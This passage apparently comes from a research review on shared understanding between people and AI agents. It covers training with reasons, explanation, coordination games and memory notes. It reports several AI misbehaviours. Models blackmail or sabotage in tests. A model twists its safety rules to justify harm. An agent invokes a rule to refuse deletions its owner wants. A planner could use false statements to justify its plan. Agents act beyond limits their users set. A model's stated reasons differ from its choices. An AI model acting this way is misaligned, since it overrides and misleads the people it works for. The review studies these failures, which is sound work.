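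The examples themselves can also include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in similar tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations in situations much like the tests. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%.

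They then had the model write new responses to such situations, with an extra instruction to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training on the responses. The assistant still declined to misbehave, but it now tended to say why. In one case it noted that altering performance data would mean falsifying records, and decided to argue openly against the unfair measure. Training on the best set of these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning, so the "reasoning" in this result is the explanation a user would see.

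The reasons may not account for the whole drop from 15% to 3%, because the extra instruction probably changed other things too, such as how deferential the responses were. Another of their experiments makes the role of reasons more plausible. In it, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (word-pieces) of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the temptation examples, and it improved the model's behaviour more in a broader audit. Advice consists almost entirely of reasons, so there was little behaviour for the model to copy. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%, which suggests that mediocre reasons don't help much.

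### Reasons or more rules?

A developer can lengthen a specification by adding reasons or more detailed rules. Li and colleagues compared these options by writing three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many sub-rules until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training for each.

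Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules, so more detail helps even without reasons. The difference was clearest in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often they found it.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and sub-rules | Rules and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
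| Qwen3 | 6% | 2% | 0% |

A bare rule can be easier to twist than a rule that comes with reasons, even though reasons give a model more material for an argument. An agent told only to "protect the project's records" could cite the rule when it refuses to let the owner delete anything. If the agent also knows that the records are for the auditors, this reading makes little sense. More specific rules would prevent the same mistake only if somebody had anticipated it.

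The comparison involved one set of five rules, two models and one family of tests, so it doesn't settle how to write a specification. Rules are also easier for people to check. The owner can quickly see whether the agent kept every draft, but may need an afternoon to judge whether it kept everything auditors might want.

### How easily examples override the documents

Real training data contains mistakes, and Baines and colleagues tested how a few of them affect a model. In their main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. It can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had little work that year, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest. In later cases where the two crews differed, the model chose the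 charter's crew 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher ignored the charter and took the cheapest crew, that rate fell to 13%.

A sensible learner might well react in the same way, though Baines and colleagues find the result surprising. All the other examples fit both motives, so the 164 were the only evidence about which motive the trainers wanted. Suppose the documents give the learner odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter, and each conflicting example is 2.7 times as likely if the trainers care about price. Three such examples multiply the odds for price by about 20, which is enough to outweigh the documents. The result is still worrying because, if the 164 examples are errors, developers would like the model to recognise that they contradict the reasons it has learned and treat them as errors, and this model didn't.

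The documents in this experiment gave it little help, however. They mostly describe dispatchers who aim to follow the charter exactly, with less on why the charter is fair, so the experiment is a better test of rules that a model has read about than of reasons. Baines and colleagues also added opposing examples to the method of Li and colleagues, whose documents do give reasons. The documents made the model only slightly more resistant to bad examples. With no opposing examples, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 6% of cases if it had trained on the documents and 44% if it hadn't. With 2% opposing examples, the figures were 31% and 65%. At 20%, the model trained on the documents misbehaved in 67% of cases, about as often as a model with no alignment training.

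The charter experiment also tested how well documents make up for missing examples. The charter has seven clauses, and the examples demonstrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents only described these clauses, without worked cases. This counts against the hope that reasons can replace demonstrations, though again the documents stated the clauses more than they explained them.

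Later training can also weaken what a model learned from documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well in difficult situations, and then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. It still did better than a model trained without the documents on questions that resembled them, but it did no better on realistic agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of documents about the constitution survived further reinforcement learning. The results may differ because OpenAI's documents were stories and reports about imaginary AI systems and didn't explain a specification. The later training may also matter, since Anthropic's was aimed at harmless behaviour and OpenAI's included no safety training.

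Training that rewards good behaviour can also generalise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements well outside the areas they had trained on. Anthropic's experience since "Teaching Claude Why" has been mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Explaining the reasons seems to be one of the better methods available, but it hasn't solved the problem of poor generalisation.

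### Sharing a reason or being shaped by it

A model can be shaped by a reason it absorbed in training and also share that reason. Parents similarly shape their children's habits, and many children later hold the same reasons as their parents. Lindley and colleagues use an operational definition of understanding, under which a model shares a reason to the extent that the reason guides what it does.

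One way to test this is to change the facts the reason depends on. Once the auditors have finished, an agent that kept the drafts because of the audit should ask what to do with them. If it has only picked up a habit of keeping drafts, it will continue to keep them, although it may still recite the reason when the owner asks.

The evidence so far is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution without acting on it. Among their experimental models, those that remembered more of it also gave better answers to open questions about values and resorted to blackmail less often, so the models had learned more than the text. But they answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, which the researchers take as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character the constitution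 describes.

The charter experiment found a wider gap between words and actions. One model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and another did so 13% of the time, but in conversation both knew the clauses and claimed about equally often to prefer following rules to making a profit. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model often considered the charter's requirements while reasoning about a voyage, and sometimes quoted them word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, a person who asked this model for its reasons would have learned little about its choices.

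A reason can also guide a model without being common ground between the model and its user. The folder's owner doesn't know which reasons the agent learned in training. A published constitution helps a little, as a shared profession helps two psychiatrists, but most users have probably never read it. The owner can rely on the agent's reasons only if the agent explains them when they matter.

### Explaining a plan to somebody who expected another

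A person usually asks a system for an explanation because it did something unexpected. Early planning programs justified a plan by showing that it was correct according to their own model of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this a soliloquy because it ignores that the person may have a different model. In their view, the system should find and explain the difference between the two models that makes its plan look wrong to the person.

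A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. Let M_R be the system's model, M_H the person's, and π* the plan that is cheapest according to M_R. An explanation is a set of changes, E, that turns M_H into an updated model, M̂. It is complete if no other plan is cheaper in the updated model:

C(π*, M̂) = min_π C(π, M̂)

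where C is the cost of a plan, which is infinite if the plan fails to reach the goal. Every change must bring the person's model closer to the system's. The shortest complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that satisfies the equation.

Suppose the owner wants no duplicates in the folder on Friday and expects the agent to delete them on Wednesday. The agent instead proposes to change a setting in the synchronisation program, which takes 10 minutes, and then delete the duplicates. The owner thinks this is a waste of time. Their models differ on four points:

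1. The owner thinks that careless colleagues made the duplicates and have now stopped. The agent knows that the synchronisation program makes them and will have made more by Friday.
2. The owner thinks that clearing the duplicates takes 5 minutes. The agent knows that it takes 20, because it has to compare the files' contents.
3. The agent knows that a colleague is editing the budget on a train.
4. The agent knows that the grant report cites 30 old spreadsheets.

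The table shows how long each plan takes in the owner's model after different explanations.

| Plan | Owner's model | After point 1 only | After point 2 only | After points 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the duplicates once | **5** | Fails | **20** | Fails |
| Clear them on Wednesday and again on Friday | 10 | **10** | 40 | 40 |
| Change the setting, then clear them once | 15 | 15 | 30 | **30** |

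The owner needs two facts to see why the agent's plan is best, so the shortest complete explanation is "The synchronisation program will make more duplicates before Friday, and each clear-up takes 20 minutes". If the agent mentions only the program, the owner can reply that the agent should just clear the folder twice. Mentioning only the 20 minutes isn't enough either. The agent can leave out the colleague on the train and the cited spreadsheets, which matter for other tasks but not for this plan.

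A short explanation can stop making sense when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before moving. Tucking the arm also lowers the body, but the person doesn't know this. If the robot explains only that it can't move with its arm out, its plan to tuck and then move makes sense. If the person later learns that the body must also be low, the robot seems to have skipped a step. A slightly longer explanation, that moving requires a low body and that tucking the arm lowers it, would still make sense after that discovery. The researchers call such an explanation monotonic. It is probably worth the extra words if the person and the system will keep working together.

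In their tests on standard planning problems, the savings depended on the task. When the models of a simulated planetary rover differed on ten points, a complete explanation needed only one or two of them. In a delivery problem with five differences, it needed four or all five. The search took at most about 20 seconds with three differences, but nearly two hours in the worst case with ten, because ten differences can combine in 1,024 ways.

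According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), participants in studies that used maps understood such explanations and thought they were necessary. But there can be more than one shortest explanation, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory. For example, an owner who is annoyed with a colleague may care far more about who made the duplicates than about how long it takes to clear them.

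The method also assumes that the system's model is right. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) argues that either model, or both, may have to change. The owner might answer that the reviewers will receive a copy of the folder made on Wednesday night, so later duplicates don't matter. In that case the original plan is the best one, and the agent was the one that needed the explanation.

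A preference for short explanations can even favor lying. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a system could use false statements to make its plan look sensible if nothing required the changes it makes to a person's model to match its own. In the folder example, the true explanation takes two changes, but the agent could use just one by falsely claiming that nobody can delete duplicates until the setting has changed. The owner would accept the plan but understand the problem less well than before.

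### Saying what the person is likely to lack

Model reconciliation requires the agent to know the owner's model, which it never does. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it does, as a simplification. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) suggests a method that requires less knowledge, in which the system records how much reason it has to think that the person shares each of its beliefs. When the person asks for an explanation, the system gives the belief it has the least reason to think they share.

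In their example, a household robot has helped bake a birthday cake and puts it on the patio. The owner asks why. The robot could answer that the cake has to stay cool, which was an important step in its reasoning, but the owner already knows that. The owner may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is cold today after several warm days. Or the owner may know both and think a patio is no place for a cake. The same action therefore needs different explanations for different people.

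The robot ranks its beliefs by what has happened between it and the owner. Facts the owner told it have the most support, followed by facts the owner must have noticed, such as the temperature of a kitchen they have just been in, and then beliefs the robot has acted on before without objection. If nothing suggests that the owner has been outside, the patio temperature has no support, so the robot mentions it.

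The folder agent could do the same when the owner asks why it wants to change a setting first. The owner set the Friday deadline and probably remembers watching the agent take 20 minutes to clear the duplicates last month, so the agent doesn't need to explain either. But the synchronisation fault has never come up. The agent can therefore answer in one sentence, "The synchronisation program is making the duplicates and will make more before Friday", and let the owner infer the rest.

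The weak point is the lowest kind of support. If the agent counts every action that the owner didn't object to as a sign of agreement, it will come to believe that the owner shares rules that the owner has never noticed. The students who left a confused chatbot without complaining would have given it a good deal of support. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties, such as beliefs that tie for last place and people who change their minds. They also tested none of this with users, so the model is still a proposal. (They use "common ground" for whatever both parties happen to know, even if neither knows that the other knows it, which is weaker than what Stalnaker and Clark mean by it.)

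They accept that some explanations shouldn't vary with the listener. A hospital or a court may need the whole chain of reasoning, in the same form for everyone. An agent that tailors its answers could also keep the full version in a file, so the owner can check whether the one-sentence answer was the right one.

### Better predictions or only more trust

An explanation can make a person more confident in a system without making them better at recognizing when it is wrong. Suppose the agent recommends what to do with 100 files and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the owner accepts 70 of the 80 good recommendations and 8 of the 20 bad ones. With explanations, the owner accepts 78 of the good ones and 16 of the bad ones.

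| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 70 | 78 |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 8 | 16 |

The owner judges 82 files correctly with or without explanations, but accepts twice as many of the agent's mistakes with them. If wrongly deleting a file is worse than wrongly keeping one, the explanations have done harm. The owner now agrees with the agent 94 times out of 100 and may well feel that the explanations have helped.

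Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no better. The overestimate shrank when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how sure the model was.

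Both experiments measured whether people trusted answers, not whether they could predict what a system would do next. Hase and Bansal tested prediction directly in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), using older programs that classified texts and tables of data. Few of the explanation methods they tried clearly improved people's predictions, and people's ratings of the explanations didn't show which ones had helped. Current models explain themselves in fluent sentences, which makes their explanations easier to follow but also makes people more likely to believe them.

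An explanation can improve people's predictions only if it matches what drives the system's behaviour. The model that praised the charter and hired the cheapest crew is an extreme case where it didn't, and a person who believed its stated reasons would have predicted most of its choices wrongly. Written reasoning may also become a less complete guide as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. This is one reason his team now looks for signs of misbehaviour in models' internal activity.

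The folder's owner can't inspect the agent's internal activity, but can test an explanation. Suppose the agent says it keeps files the auditors might need. The owner could pick ten files, including a recent one that no auditor would want and an old one that the grant report cites, and use that explanation to predict in writing what the agent will do with each. If the explanation is true and the owner has understood it, most of the predictions will be right. If the agent keeps the recent file and deletes the old one, it is probably still going by the date.

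## Experience: learning about each other by working together

Suppose the owner and the agent have now cleaned up ten project folders together and have learned things about each other that nobody told them. The owner has seen that the agent handles spreadsheets well but makes mistakes with scanned receipts, and so checks every scan. The agent has learned to leave a file alone while the owner has it open, because the owner undid its changes whenever it didn't. Both treat a file left in the top folder overnight as one the agent should deal with, though neither has ever said so.

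People often can't put into words what they learn about a partner by working together, and they may not notice that they have learned it. This knowledge is also tied to that partner, so habits that work well between two long-time partners can fail with a new one. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with a cooking game.

### Agents that have only played with themselves

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both earn the same points. They can't talk, so each has to work out from the other's movements who will fetch the next onion and which way to walk.

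Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays many games against copies of itself. This works well in chess, where an opponent's bad move only helps the agent. In cooperative games, where the players share a score, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players.

The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but had settled on habits that people didn't share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk the same way round, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the upper one, and would wait for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the lower one.

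Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to imitate recorded human players, then trained an agent to play with that model. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulations, probably because real people learned the self-play agents' habits. For example, they learned to stay out of a corner that the agent kept walking through. The simulated people couldn't learn, so the simulations underestimated the self-play agents.

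### Two conventions

An example shows why self-play leads to this. Suppose an agent and a human partner cook in a symmetrical ring-shaped kitchen. They make 5 soups if they walk the same way round, and 1 if they walk in opposite directions and collide. Half of all people walk each way. The agent could stand still and pass onions across the counter, which gives 4 soups whatever the partner does. It could also watch which way the partner sets off and follow, which takes a little time and gives 4.5 soups.

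| What the agent does | Soups if the person walks clockwise | Soups if the person walks anticlockwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks clockwise | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Always walks anticlockwise | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Passes onions across the counter | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Watches the person, then follows | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Self-play teaches an agent one of the two walking habits, because an agent makes 5 soups when its copy has the same habit. Which habit it learns is random, so two agents trained separately will collide half the time, even though each works perfectly with its own copy.

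Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a remedy for games with such symmetries. During training, their method randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for each partner, so that one agent's "clockwise" may be the other's "anticlockwise". The agent looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

J(π¹, φ(π²))

where J is the score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling. In the kitchen, walking now averages 3 soups and passing onions still gives 4, so other-play chooses to pass onions. It won't choose to watch and follow, because two agents that both wait for the other to set off make no soup at all.

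In the original example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They earn a point if they choose the same lever, except that one lever is worth only 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the other nine, so two people who choose among them match one time in nine, and both do better by pulling the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. One kind of self-play agent averaged 24 points out of 25 with the partner it had trained with, but only 2.5 with agents that had trained separately by the same method. Other-play raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.3. When 20 members of a board game club played with the best other-play agent and a leading self-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the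 self-play agent.

### People do use conventions

Other-play teaches agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, but according to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), agents trained this way fail to coordinate with partners who use specialised conventions. Other-play can also leave several equally good policies, and *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a rule for choosing among them.

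In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much Hanabi players depend on conventions. For every card played, they calculated the chance that the play would fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If 40% of plays should fail with only that knowledge but 14% do, something else, most likely conventions, must account for the difference of 26 percentage points.

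That gap was about 26 points in 425 human games, under 2 points for agents trained to take hints literally, and about 22 for agents that had learned the most conventions. Much of the remaining difference came from hints that people use to point to a card other than the one they touch. When the hint was about colour, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for those agents. The agents still scored higher overall (24.2 against 18.5), so using more conventions doesn't mean playing better. The people also belonged to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they had learned some of them from instruction.

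A recent variant, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), lets agents coordinate on whatever both are attending to when nothing else distinguishes the options. Ann and Bob used the candle in much the same way.

### Partners who vary and partners who adapt

Most recent work on Overcooked trains the agent with many different partners, including clumsy ones. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. The agent trained with deliberately different conventions was the only one with which people scored better than they would have with an expert human partner.

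Variety in skill and habit isn't enough if all the training partners want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained only with partners who pursued the highest score added onions to the player's tomatoes anyway, which made the soup worthless. In the terms used for the project folder, the agent understood the goal but missed the preference.

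Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchens as well as the partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that training on arbitrary kitchens might force an agent to learn more general habits. They were partly right, since self-play across many kitchens does help agents work with people, but the agents still form conventions of their own. In a simpler game where two players had to meet at the same place, these self-play agents scored about half as much as Zhang's agents when both the partner and the meeting places were new.

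Seventy-three people then played short Overcooked games with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. They scored highest with Zhang's agent, which had never trained in either kitchen, and rated it the most adaptable. During training, this agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does. Its internal state reflected its partner's skill more clearly as the game went on. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but used the onion to complete a soup in another pot if its partner was weaker, so that at least one soup would get cooked. However, its estimates of people's skill only loosely matched the experience they reported, and it estimated general skill rather than what a person was about to do.

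Predicting the partner's next step seems to help too. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an agent that did this scored higher with real people in all five kitchens than versions without the full method. If it predicted that the person would deliver a finished soup, it could start on the next onions instead of also going for a dish.

When two partners both adapt to each other, they can fail to coordinate. Suppose a person starts a tomato salad and the agent starts a potato salad. If each switches to the other's recipe, they still don't match, and they may keep swapping. To avoid this, *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) first trains partners to adapt to several fixed players, then trains the final agent with those partners. In a study with 25 people, the resulting agents succeeded more often than earlier agents, and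 people found them more responsive.

In a study with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that agents still generally scored lower with people than with other agents. These agents are small networks trained for one game in which players can't talk, whereas a language model can ask its partner which way they are going. But conversation doesn't remove the problem, since GPT-5.2 did badly with people in the basket game even though they could chat freely.

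A partner's reasons are harder to learn than their movements. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs of people drew a route together, then reported what they had thought their partner intended at each of 2,987 actions. These reports helped language models predict what people would do next, but the models still had limited ability to infer what people had been thinking.

### Swapping roles

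In human teams, members sometimes swap jobs so that each learns what the other needs. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah tried this with 36 people and a robot in *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013). One partner placed screws and the other drilled them in. When the person took the robot's job, the robot could learn how the person wanted that job done. When they swapped back, the person could see what the robot now expected. A comparison group instead trained the robot by rewarding good actions.

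After swapping roles, the two partners worked at the same time 71% more than in the comparison group, and people spent 41% less time waiting. The robot had received demonstrations as well as practice in the other role, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The owner of the folder could try something similar by sorting one batch while the agent proposes corrections, then swapping for the next. The corrections would show the owner what the agent has learned to look for.

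### Learning where a system fails

People also learn about the system from working with it, and some of what they learn is wrong. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), mentions users who think a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells version-control software what to leave out. These users may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. Researchers study such beliefs with different methods, including interviews, drawings and prediction tests, so their results are hard to compare.

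The most useful thing to learn about an AI system is probably where it fails, because the person then knows what to check. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had people decide when to accept a simulated AI system's recommendations. People did better when the system's errors followed a simple rule and when the errors occurred every time the rule applied. Language models' failures are harder to learn, since Laban and colleagues found that the same model could do well and badly on the same instruction. One good result is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good.

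People still draw conclusions from a few results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people's expectations changed after they saw a model answer a question correctly or incorrectly. People generalised in consistent ways, much as they might about another person. For example, someone who sees a model solve a hard physics problem may expect it to manage easy arithmetic, though a model that can do the first may fail at the second.

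When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People who see a strong model succeed can come to trust it on questions it gets wrong, whereas seeing a weak model's mistakes discourages them from relying on it. Those models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but this also gives people less practice at predicting them.

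### When an update breaks what people have learned

Suppose the agent decides correctly about 80 of 100 files, and all 20 mistakes are scanned receipts. The owner knows this, checks the 20 scans and corrects them, so all 100 files end up in the right place. The developer then releases one of two updates, and the owner keeps checking only the scans.

| Version | Files right before checking | Files the old version got right and this one gets wrong | Files right after the owner checks the scans |
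|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | – | 100 |
| Update that masters scans but mishandles 10 spreadsheets | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Update that fixes 5 scans | 85 | 0 | 100 |

The update is more accurate, but the team performs worse because the owner spends the same effort checking 20 scans that are now fine and never sees the 10 misplaced spreadsheets.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update could raise a system's accuracy but lower the team's performance. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In the example, compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%, for the update that masters scans and 100% for the other. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on the three prediction tasks they tested, so they proposed a training objective that adds a penalty for new errors.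 This usually means giving up some accuracy.

The case for compatibility is weaker if the owner can find out what changed. If the developer told the owner that the new version is reliable on scans but no longer on spreadsheets, the owner could check the spreadsheets and still benefit from the better version. But developers can rarely describe a language model's new errors that precisely, and the owner may not even know that the model was updated.

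### From a conversation to a stored note

The system has to learn from people's reactions, but users give models little feedback, and the feedback they do give is poor (Sharma and colleagues, 2026, cited in Lindley and colleagues). A thumbs-down on a clean-up of 105 files, for example, doesn't identify the file that was wrong. Many assistants therefore also keep notes on past conversations, and the quality of those notes matters a good deal.

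*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows what happens to such notes. In one test conversation, an assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by the author over ones read by celebrities. The user doesn't respond to the suggestion and instead asks when their passport expires. A memory program called LangMem then condenses the conversation into a note that the user prefers audiobooks read by the author. When the user later wants another audiobook, the program retrieves the note, and all four language models tested buy the author's version without asking. One of them explains that it is following the user's preference.

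The assistant is now treating its own suggestion as a fact about the user. Even a true preference wouldn't settle what the assistant may do. Someone can dislike sales calls without having authorised an assistant to decline them. A person can also agree to an arrangement for one project without preferring it in general. Both parties to an agreement know they have accepted it, whereas a preference can be stored in a file that the user has never seen.

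Chen and colleagues built 160 scenarios around ten invented users, with conversation histories of 18 sessions over several months. Each scenario has five versions, for a total of 800 tests. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations from now on whenever the user's calendar is free. Depending on the version, the user accepts, ignores the offer, accepts it only for friends from a painting class, or accepts and later changes the arrangement. In the fifth version, the assistant never makes the offer. A colleague later invites the user for birthday drinks, and the assistant should accept directly only if the user agreed to the general arrangement.

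The main score gives an agent credit only if it acts in the version where the user accepted the offer and asks in the version where the user ignored it, so an agent that always asks scores zero. Across four memory programs and four models, scores ranged from 0% to 23%. Even with the whole conversation history available, they were only 3% to 14%. One combination that scored 75% on an existing test of changing preferences scored 23% here.

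The researchers traced where the information about acceptance went missing. The table shows the share of each system's errors that occurred at each of three stages, excluding errors that were unclear or occurred without usable evidence.

| What the agent had | Lost in writing the note | Lost in retrieval | Available, but the agent acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0% | 0% | 71% |
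| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% |

A-Mem usually stored the user's reply but couldn't find it later, because a short "yes" contains no words about invitations or audiobooks for a search to match. Agents also lost track of limits users had set. One user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only", but three of the four models later set up a video call with somebody else without asking, even when they had the full conversation to read.

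Storing more in memory could make the problem worse. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to one program's notes, a Qwen model acted on ignored proposals 53% of the time, up from 26%. In two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals that reached memory were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user.

The four models were small and inexpensive, and the main tests of DeepSeek's model ran without reasoning. When the researchers told that model which proposals the user had accepted, its score rose to 43% without reasoning and 73% with it. When it reasoned over the raw conversation instead, it scored 16%. A stronger model would probably do better in both cases, but the comparison suggests that a clear record of accepted proposals helps more than reasoning does.

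Chen and colleagues therefore add a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words show this. The agent checks the ledger and the original conversation before any action with real consequences. With the full history available, this method raised DeepSeek's score from 6% to 56% and Qwen's from 13% to 49%. With LangMem, it cut Qwen's rate of unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%. The agents still got about half of the pairs wrong.

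Real conversations are also less clear than the test. Of users' replies to 395 proposals from assistants, only 7% explicitly accepted, while 41% implied acceptance by carrying on and 24% ignored the proposal. If an assistant offers to book in-person classes from now on and the user answers "Email me the schedule and the address", the user has probably agreed to this class but may not have thought about the next one. An agent will act without authority if it treats every such reply as standing permission, but it will annoy people if it waits for an explicit "yes" every time.

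The folder agent could record just what happened: "The owner let me archive the scans in March. We have not agreed what to do with later ones." If it keeps this note in a file the owner reads, the owner can make a standing arrangement or rule one out with a single edit.

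## How the kind of interaction changes what must be shared

Different activities require people and AI systems to share different things, and make it easier or harder for each to check what the other has understood. A person carrying a table with a robot needs to know within a second whether it is about to turn, while an owner can settle next month's arrangement with an agent by editing a note.

### How the medium changes the cost of checking

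Clark and Brennan describe eight properties that a medium of communication may have. Each makes some kind of checking easier.

| Property | What it means | How it helps people check understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both are in the same surroundings. | Pointing or looking shows which object somebody means. |
| Visibility | They can see each other. | A nod or a puzzled look takes almost no effort. |
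| Audibility | They speak. | Tone and timing can signal doubt. |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives as the sender produces it. | The listener can query a mistake before anyone builds on it. |
| Simultaneity | Both can send at once. | The listener can say "uh huh" without interrupting. |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order. | Both know which message a reply answers. |
| Reviewability | Messages last. | The reader can look back instead of asking again. |
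| Revisability | The sender can edit before sending. | The sender can remove an ambiguity before anyone sees it. |

Face-to-face conversation has the first six properties, and email has only the last two. A phone call has the four from audibility to sequentiality.

When a medium lacks one of these properties, people have to compensate. In conversation, a long pause can suggest that the speaker has finished or is unwilling to answer, so people start talking before they have found the right words and let the listener help. Someone writing an email can spend an hour on one sentence without the reader noticing. But a reader who misunderstands that sentence may act on the mistake for a day before the writer finds out, so writers revise before sending to prevent misunderstandings. Taking turns is also slow by email, so people do more in each message or, as Brennan puts it, ground larger instalments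 than they would in speech.

A chat with a language model falls between a phone call and an email. Replies arrive quickly and in order, as on the phone, and both parties can reread earlier messages, as in email. An agent that works for an hour before reporting is closer to email, and it can do a lot of work between messages. If it misunderstands what the owner means by "old versions" at the start, the owner may not find out until it reports on 105 files.

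Clark and Brennan were writing about people, for whom producing words takes effort. A language model can write three pages in seconds, but its user reads no faster than before. Minimizing their joint effort is therefore probably close to minimizing the person's effort. If the model gives a full account of every file it moved, the owner has to read it and may skim past the one file that matters.

### Seeing the same work

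A shared view of the work can replace much of this talk. To find out how, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) had pairs of students solve block puzzles over an audio link (*Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*). A "helper" who could see the finished pattern told a "worker" which four of eight blocks to use and where to put them.

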